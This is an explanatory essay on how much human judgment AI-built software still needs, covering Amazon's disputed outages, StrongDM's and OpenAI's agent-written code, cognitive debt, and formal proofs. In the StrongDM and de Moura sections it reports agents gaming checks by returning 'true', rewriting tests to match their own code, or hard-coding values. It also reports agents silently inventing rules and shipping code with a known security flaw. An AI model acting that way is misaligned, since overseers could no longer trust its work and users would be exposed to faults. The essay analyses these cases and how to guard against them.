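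DORA's *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026) predicts a temporary period of instability when organizations adopt AI. Its sample calculator assumes that the change failure rate rises from 5% to 6%. InfoQ (2026) reports that this increase adds $344,000 in downtime costs, which is an illustrative figure rather than a finding.

The consultancy Thoughtworks cites data from CircleCI, a company that runs automatic builds and tests. In the latest data, the success rate of these runs on teams' main code fell to 70.8%, the lowest in five years. But a failed build can stop a bad change before users see it, and the figure doesn't show whether AI caused the drop.

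### The dispute over Amazon's outages

In early March 2026, an outage of nearly six hours stopped customers of Amazon's online shop from buying anything or seeing prices. heise's *AI coding tools caused outages at Amazon* reports that the official explanation was a faulty software update. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, cites a Financial Times count of four high-severity incidents in one week.

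The Financial Times saw a briefing note for an internal meeting about the outages. According to Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026), the note described a trend of incidents with a "high blast radius", meaning each affected a large part of the system, and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among several factors. Roytburg adds that someone deleted the reference to AI before the meeting.

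Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved AI tools. In that case, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that a tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon calls the cause "unrelated to AI" and blames its own systems for letting the engineer's error spread too far. But by this account, the tool's advice contributed to the error, even if better safeguards would have limited its spread. Amazon doesn't say whether this incident was the six-hour outage.

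| Claim | What supports or contradicts it |
|---|---|
| Amazon's shop had several outages within about a week | Amazon confirms it |
| Wrong advice from an AI tool played a part in one incident | Amazon confirms it but does not accept that AI was the cause |
| AI-written code caused outages | Press reports based on internal documents and unnamed sources suggested it; Amazon denies it |
| AI-assisted changes contributed to a longer trend of incidents | The internal note listed them as one factor but doesn't establish how much they mattered |
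| Amazon now requires senior engineers to approve AI-assisted changes | The press reported it; Amazon denies any new approval requirement |

On the last point, Roytburg also cites documents that CNBC obtained, in which an Amazon executive promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shop. This could mean extra checks for all such changes, whether or not AI was involved.

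An allegation like this can easily become part of the statistics. OECD's *AI-Assisted Code Changes Cause Major Outages at Amazon* (2026), a machine-written entry in a database of AI incidents, presents AI-assisted code as the established cause and includes Amazon's cloud business, AWS, among the affected services. Amazon denies both claims. Anyone who counts such entries to measure the harm from AI code would count this disputed case as confirmed.

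To settle the question, Amazon would have to publish its technical findings on each incident. To show that AI-assisted changes are riskier in general, it would also have to compare their failure rate with that of other changes of similar size and importance. But in both accounts, errors spread too widely, which staged release is meant to prevent. In Amazon's case, the stages might need to cover engineers' manual actions as well as new code.

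### Whom to expose and when to stop

Randomly chosen customers provide the best evidence because volunteers may use the shop differently, but only the volunteers have agreed to take the risk. The owners could begin with employees and volunteers to catch obvious faults, then move to a random 1% of customers. They might leave out a clinic that orders medical supplies until the end, because a failed order could harm its patients.

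The owners also have to decide how much harm they will accept and whether they can compensate the people affected. They should write down the stopping rule before the release, since a team that has worked on a new version for months will be tempted to explain away a bad result. Someone needs the authority to stop a release even when its measurements look normal. If three customers phone about double charges, an operator shouldn't have to wait for the error rate to rise.

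Live systems also raise questions that nobody considered beforehand. Krentsel and colleagues imagine an agent that has handled thousands of refunds below $100 and then receives its first request for a four-figure sum. They think it should ask a person, because the earlier decisions give no clear guidance. Playtech cites a 2026 survey in which 44% of organizations required human involvement when AI fixes problems that directly affect customers. PagerDuty, which ran the survey, sells software for handling incidents.

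But people who handle only rare emergencies get little practice. Krentsel and colleagues warn that automation can leave operators with the hardest cases while taking away the routine work that prepared them. The shop could have its operators practice withdrawing a version by hand a few times a year, on a quiet morning when nothing is wrong.

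## Practitioners' accounts of what people still decide

Every technique described so far leaves some decisions to people, such as how to settle a contradiction in a manual or how many failed payments a canary may cause. Practitioners disagree about how much of this work people have to keep doing. One camp thinks nobody needs to read the code if the checks on the finished system are good enough. Another thinks somebody must understand the system so that it can still be changed or repaired. A third wants people to write precise specifications and have machines prove that the code meets them.

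### Leaving the code unread

*Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026) describes a three-person team at StrongDM, which sells software for controlling access to other systems. The team forbids people to write or review code. Early on, it found that an agent could pass a narrow test with a function that simply returned "true". An agent could also rewrite any test stored with the code to match what it had built.

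The team now relies on scenarios, which are end-to-end stories about a user, often stored where the coding agents can't see them. A language model judges each run, and the team calculates "satisfaction", the share of all runs that would probably satisfy the user. The runs use simulated copies of six outside services, including Slack and Google Docs, so the team can run thousands of scenarios an hour without touching the real services.

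Willison (2026), in *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software*, reports on a visit to the team in October 2025. As he understood it, an agent built each simulated service from the public documentation of the real one. One of the team's founders later added that they aimed for full compatibility with each service's most popular client libraries. A payment service simulated this way would probably discard idempotency keys after 24 hours, because Stripe's guide mentions that behavior, but it would not slow down at 50 requests a minute unless somebody had published that limit.

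An average can also hide the most serious failures. If an access manager lets a former employee into the payroll system in five of 10,000 simulated requests, its satisfaction score could still be 99.95%. The team would need a separate rule against any such failure. And if agents revise the program after seeing which scenarios failed, those scenarios become ordinary development tests.

OpenAI tried something similar on a larger scale. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an internal product of about a million lines, all written by the company's Codex agents over five months. Three engineers, later seven, directed the agents, which merged roughly 1,500 pull requests averaging about 670 lines each. At 3.5 requests per engineer per day, each engineer would have had to read some 2,300 lines a day to review them all. Human review is optional, and agents do almost all the reviewing.

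The engineers put their effort into the harness, meaning the tools, documents and checks around the agents. Each agent can start its own copy of the product, operate it through a browser and search its logs. Automatic checks restrict which parts of the code may depend on which others. The team spent every Friday cleaning up poor code until it wrote down its preferences as rules and had agents look for violations.

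People still choose what to build, turn users' complaints into acceptance criteria and judge the results. Lopopolo says the team merges quickly because "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive", which is reasonable for a product whose users are mostly colleagues. He admits that nobody knows whether the design will stay coherent over several years. OpenAI sells Codex, so it has an interest in the experiment's success.

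Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* responds to StrongDM by warning that if similar models write and judge the code, they may share blind spots. When the software fails, nobody may know why, and the engineers may have lost the skill to find out. The essay adds that customers and auditors have no standard for deciding whether a satisfaction score is high enough, and that existing liability rules are based on the assumption that somebody looked at the work.

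StrongDM's people do look at the scenarios, so that last point is slightly overstated. StrongDM says on its site that people define what the system should do and which constraints matter. *Harness Engineering*, a commentary on Martin Fowler's website, takes a more moderate view of OpenAI's experiment. It argues that a good harness should direct human attention to where it matters most, without necessarily trying to eliminate it.

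McCarthy also claims that since late 2024, agents' work has grown more correct over long runs instead of accumulating errors. In Cuadron and Gupta's experiments, agents' errors compounded. StrongDM's agents get feedback from scenarios, which the agents in those experiments lacked, but McCarthy publishes no failure rates that would show whether their errors compound too.

### Keeping someone who understands the system

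The computer scientist Peter Naur argued in "Programming as Theory Building" (1985) that a program is more than its source code. As Storey summarizes his idea in *cognitive debt* (2026), a program is also a theory in its developers' minds of what it does, how it carries out their intentions and how people can change it. In a large project, many people each hold a fragment of the theory.

Storey, a professor of computer science, calls the loss of this understanding "cognitive debt". One of her student teams built a product quickly, but by the seventh or eighth week the students could no longer make simple changes without breaking something. They blamed messy code. When she questioned them, nobody could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts were meant to work together.

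The shop could run into the same trouble. Suppose its engineers cut the payment timeout from 30 seconds to 5 so that a failed provider wouldn't occupy every worker. A year later, an agent notices that some charges take 8 seconds and restores the 30-second timeout. Fewer payments fail and every test passes, but the next provider outage takes down the whole shop. Someone who remembered why the timeout was 5 seconds would have stopped the change. *Beyond the 'Diff'* warns of a similar danger in old code, where an apparently useless delay may prevent a rare fault that nobody documented.

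Storey recommends that at least one person fully understand each AI-generated change before release, and that teams record the reasons for changes and meet regularly to rebuild their shared understanding. At the pace of OpenAI's team, fully understanding each change would take up most of the working day.

People have always depended on things they don't understand, but doing so is much safer with a component that has a stable, well-tested purpose than with a whole business system whose purpose keeps changing. *Cognitive Debt and the Future of Programming* calls abstraction "a license to forget" and gives cars and bank accounts as examples. Few programmers could explain the machine code that their compiler produces, but they can rely on it because the programming language has a defined meaning and mature compilers seldom depart from it. A plain-English request to an agent has no such definition.

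Lopopolo's more practical answer is to write the theory down. His team stores designs, plans and decisions alongside the code, because an agent can't use knowledge that exists only in a chat or in somebody's head. A note explaining the 5-second timeout might have prevented the shop's outage. Participants in a roundtable described in *Skills for the future software profession* (2026) expect agents to hold knowledge of the software and people to hold knowledge of the organization. Setting the timeout requires both kinds of knowledge, since it depends on how workers share requests and on how much the owners care about keeping the shop open.

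There is little direct evidence for either side. Storey's account of a student team is one anecdote, and messy code may have contributed to the team's problems. *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (2026) acknowledges that incomplete understanding is an old problem in software. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (2026) reviewed 76 practitioner sources and found many reports of harm and many proposed remedies, but says researchers still need to validate measures of understanding and test the remedies on real teams. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) likewise says that studies of how well people understand particular AI-built software are rare.

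A direct test would be to give the same urgent repairs to two teams with the same agents, one that had followed the system's development and one that had only the code and its documents. If the second team did as well as the first, Naur's theory would matter less than Storey thinks.

### Writing the specification and proving the code

Proving software correct used to take too much work for most projects. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) gives the example of seL4, a formally verified operating-system kernel. Its 8,700 lines of C needed about 200,000 lines of proof and 20 person-years of work, or about half a person-day per line of code. Kleppmann expects language models to greatly reduce this work. A model can propose any number of bad proofs, because a small proof checker rejects them and the model can try again. People could then stop reading AI-written code, just as they don't read a compiler's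 output.

Leonardo de Moura, who created the proof language Lean, makes the same case in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026). His main example is zlib, a widely used compression library. With little human guidance, Anthropic's Claude wrote a version in Lean, ran the library's existing tests on it and proved that decompressing compressed data returns the original, at every compression level, for any data smaller than about 1.07 billion bytes.

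The theorem covers more cases than any test could, but it doesn't cover everything a user wants from zlib. A program that never made a file smaller could satisfy it. So could a compressor and decompressor that used the same wrong file format, so it matters that the new version also passed the old tests. In February 2026, Claude's proof covered a version written for clarity, and work on a faster one was still under way.

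De Moura also argues that proved parts combine safely if they share a specification. The payment example shows how this could work:

1. The specification of the payment function says that after a timeout, the provider may have charged the customer once or not at all.
2. The specification of the retry function says that it may only run operations that are safe to repeat after a timeout.
3. To join the two, the prover must show that a repeated payment has no further effect. It can't, because the first attempt may have succeeded and the second would charge again.
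4. The proof fails, and the engineers learn of the double charge before any customer does.

This is an advantage over unit tests, which both functions passed, but it depends on the first line being correct. If somebody had written there that a timeout means no charge, the proof would succeed and customers would still pay twice.

Kleppmann concedes that the hard part will be knowing whether the proved properties are the ones people care about. De Moura adds that a specification for a voting system or a medical device contains value judgments, and that writing them down lets others inspect them but doesn't settle them. Krentsel and colleagues write that engineers often formalize only part of the requirements to keep a proof manageable, and that a proof of the wrong statement is more persuasive than a passed test of the same statement.

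De Moura is less convincing about testing. He says that the C compiler built by Carlini's agents hard-codes values to pass its tests and "will not generalize". Regehr's fuzzing suggests otherwise, because the compiler needed only a few repairs to handle new random programs.

### What practitioners' writing can show

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* is the largest attempt to organize practitioners' views. Its researchers collected 38,709 web articles and Reddit threads, used a language model to remove irrelevant ones, and drew a random sample of 3,100 from 2025 and 2026. Three AI coders labeled each passage and attached a quotation to each label. One coder read neutrally, one looked for harm from agents and automated review, and one looked for benefits. The researchers then built a causal model by hand, with 26 factors and 67 links.

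Many of these problems reinforce one another. Agents produce more changes, so reviewers read each one less closely, and polished code makes them less suspicious. Shallow reading leaves them with a poorer understanding of the system and less practice at finding faults, so their later reviews get worse. Concentrating on intent and architecture doesn't fully solve the problem, because even an attentive reviewer working at that level may never learn how the code behaves in detail.

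The model also includes remedies. Skeptical reviewers read more closely and find more faults, though they take longer. Practitioners disagree about whether a formal review policy causes delay. The researchers propose that this depends on the policy's scope, since requiring human approval only for risky changes should shorten the wait, while requiring it for every change should lengthen it.

These are hypotheses drawn from what people write, as the researchers acknowledge. The 3,100 opinions are a count of documents, not people, and only 2,669 of them received any labels. Early adopters and companies with something to sell write more than everyone else, and a language model may have written some of the texts. The coders looked for harm and benefit by design, so the labels can't show how common each view is.

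Such accounts are useful for suggesting mechanisms that other data can test. The claim about overload fits the records from the company where output doubled, but it fits the researchers' own analysis of GitHub less well. In that analysis, the share of agents' merged changes that no person had reviewed fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, close to the rate for human-written changes. But other conclusions from the same data depended on whether a developer who checks the work of an agent they started counts as an independent reviewer.

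Surveys have a related limit. Organizations told PagerDuty that they had a rule requiring human involvement in certain AI repairs, but we can't tell from this whether the people involved caught any mistakes.

### Five kinds of judgment

"Human judgment" covers several jobs, and agents have taken over some of them much further than others.

| Judgment | Example in the shop | What agents already do |
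|---|---|---|
| Stating intent | Nobody may pay twice for one order | Turn existing documents into lists of requirements |
| Resolving ambiguity | "One discount per customer" may mean per account, person or household | Notice some conflicts and ask |
| Choosing an oracle | Count the charges in the provider's records | Write tests and rules, and judge finished runs |
| Triaging findings | Decide whether two $40 charges are a fault or two real orders | Reproduce failures, rank reports and discard likely false alarms |
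| Accepting risk | Expose 24,000 customers to a checkout that may fail more often | Merge their own changes where a team allows it |

Agents can infer some unstated intent. In Deng and colleagues' tests, asking for code that was "ready for production" was enough to prevent many security flaws. Most applications share such expectations, so a model can learn them from examples. Krentsel and colleagues give a harder case, in which a user deletes a file and the company later restores a backup. Whether the file should reappear depends on what this company has promised its users, which a model can't learn from more examples of ordinary deletion.

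Ambiguous requirements are dangerous when an agent interprets them without telling anyone. Krentsel and colleagues imagine an agent that invents a rule and silently drops duplicate refund requests. They suggest having agents search for cases where two readings of a requirement lead to different results, then ask a person to choose. The agent should show the cases before its recommendation so that the person forms an independent opinion. They cite research in which asking clarifying questions before coding reduced bugs, but whom to ask and how to present the question remain open problems.

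Agents now write most of the oracles in the projects described earlier, with mixed results. Naziri and colleagues' agent found real bugs in established programs, but most of the raw failures they sampled came from mistaken expectations in the tests. In Cuadron and Gupta's experiments, models that judged finished implementations were right only about half the time, which is a reason to doubt satisfaction scores from AI judges. StrongDM could measure its judge's accuracy by having people judge a few hundred of the same runs.

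Triage has shifted furthest from people to agents, because an agent can often rerun a failure to see whether it is real. Agents are worse at deciding which findings matter. For example, the agents that wrote the two research papers treated fatal objections like minor ones.

None of this evidence shows an agent making a good decision to accept a risk. Some agents in Deng and colleagues' tests noticed a security flaw and delivered the code anyway. An agent can estimate the chance of harm, perhaps better than a person can, but deciding that customers should bear that risk also requires somebody who will answer to them and pay for the damage.

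### Who checks the checks?

If an agent writes the tests, somebody has to check them. If another agent checks them, somebody has to check that agent's work, and so on. Adding agents to this chain helps only with mistakes that agents can detect from the available material.

Suppose the shop's tests omit 100 rules that the owners care about. An attentive reader could work out 70 of them from the documents, but only the owners know the other 30. If each AI reviewer in turn finds half of what remains of the 70, three reviewers would leave about 39 of the 100 rules missing, and ten would leave about 30. More reviewers would not find those 30, but an hour with the owners might uncover several.

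The last check in the chain therefore has to be something other than another opinion based on the same documents. For a proof, it can be a checker small enough for people to audit. In de Moura's design, the checker is a few thousand lines long and has independent versions in other languages. It can establish whether the proof is valid, but not whether the team proved the right thing. De Moura mentions that a project to verify Rabia, a method for keeping computers in agreement, found an inconsistency in an earlier formal verification that two separate tools had missed.

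Other chains of checks end in evidence that the agents didn't produce, such as the provider's record of charges or the build files of the Linux kernel. A team can also evaluate a test without reading it, by planting faults and seeing whether the test catches them. Someone must still choose faults like the ones that matter, or the exercise will have the same gap as the original tests.

Permissions help keep such a chain intact. StrongDM hides scenarios from its coding agents, and Chen and Cheng prevent the agent from changing its specifications or checks on its own authority. As a matter of policy, they treat the model as unreliable however capable it becomes, because better average performance doesn't show that a particular system is correct. People still decide when to change the checks, but they have much less to read than the whole program.

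### Size, novelty and stakes

Krentsel and colleagues argue that human judgment will become the scarcest resource. A company can buy more computing power and better models, but it can't easily get more attention from the few people entitled to say what it wants.

The arithmetic supports these accounts as long as some decisions stay with people. Suppose a feature takes 100 hours, with 90 for coding and testing and 10 for deciding what to build and whether to accept it. If agents cut the 90 hours to 9, the feature takes 19 hours, and those decisions take more than half of that time. Even if coding and testing took no time, the feature would still take 10 hours. Lopopolo's team reached this limit when human testing capacity became its bottleneck.

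The 10 hours aren't fixed, because how much human judgment is needed depends on how many decisions are new. OpenAI's engineers turned their Friday cleanup into rules that agents now apply. Krentsel and colleagues similarly want people to delegate routine decisions and agents to reuse decisions already recorded. In one project they cite, agents condensed thousands of records of their own work into 14 types of failure, which a person can read in minutes.

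The projects described earlier suggest that how much people must decide depends less on size alone than one might expect. Sumner spent about three hours agreeing on translation rules before agents ported half a million lines of Bun, though he then supervised the port for 11 days. The operator of the Linux utilities study repeatedly had to settle conflicts between manuals, tests and original programs, although none of the agents' versions exceeded 20,000 lines. Size matters more when the parts can interact freely. Twenty modules form 190 possible pairs, so restricting which modules may depend on one another, as OpenAI's team did, leaves people fewer combinations to consider.

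Novelty seems to matter more than size. Carlini's agents built a 100,000-line compiler without supervision because they could use GCC to settle many questions about correct behavior. The two AI-written research papers were much smaller, but no reference answer existed, and it took experts to see that the agents had drawn the wrong conclusions.

Higher stakes mainly raise the standard of evidence. Showing that the failure rate is below a lower limit takes more test runs without a failure, which computers may be able to carry out. People have to decide whether that limit is low enough, who should face the risk first and what to do about irreversible harm.

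This comparison is rough because the projects differ in many other ways. Krentsel and colleagues propose benchmarks whose requirements have hidden omissions and which record how often the agents ask a person for help. Researchers could use these to vary size, novelty and stakes one at a time.

In the meantime, a team can count its own decisions. Suppose the shop's agents make 200 changes a week and its people can judge 20 of them properly. In a normal week, 8 changes might affect payments or personal data and 5 others might raise new questions, so people can judge all 13. When the shop starts selling subscriptions, 40 changes a week might raise new questions, even though the program has grown by only a few percent. The agents must then wait for answers, or somebody must decide which questions they may guess at.
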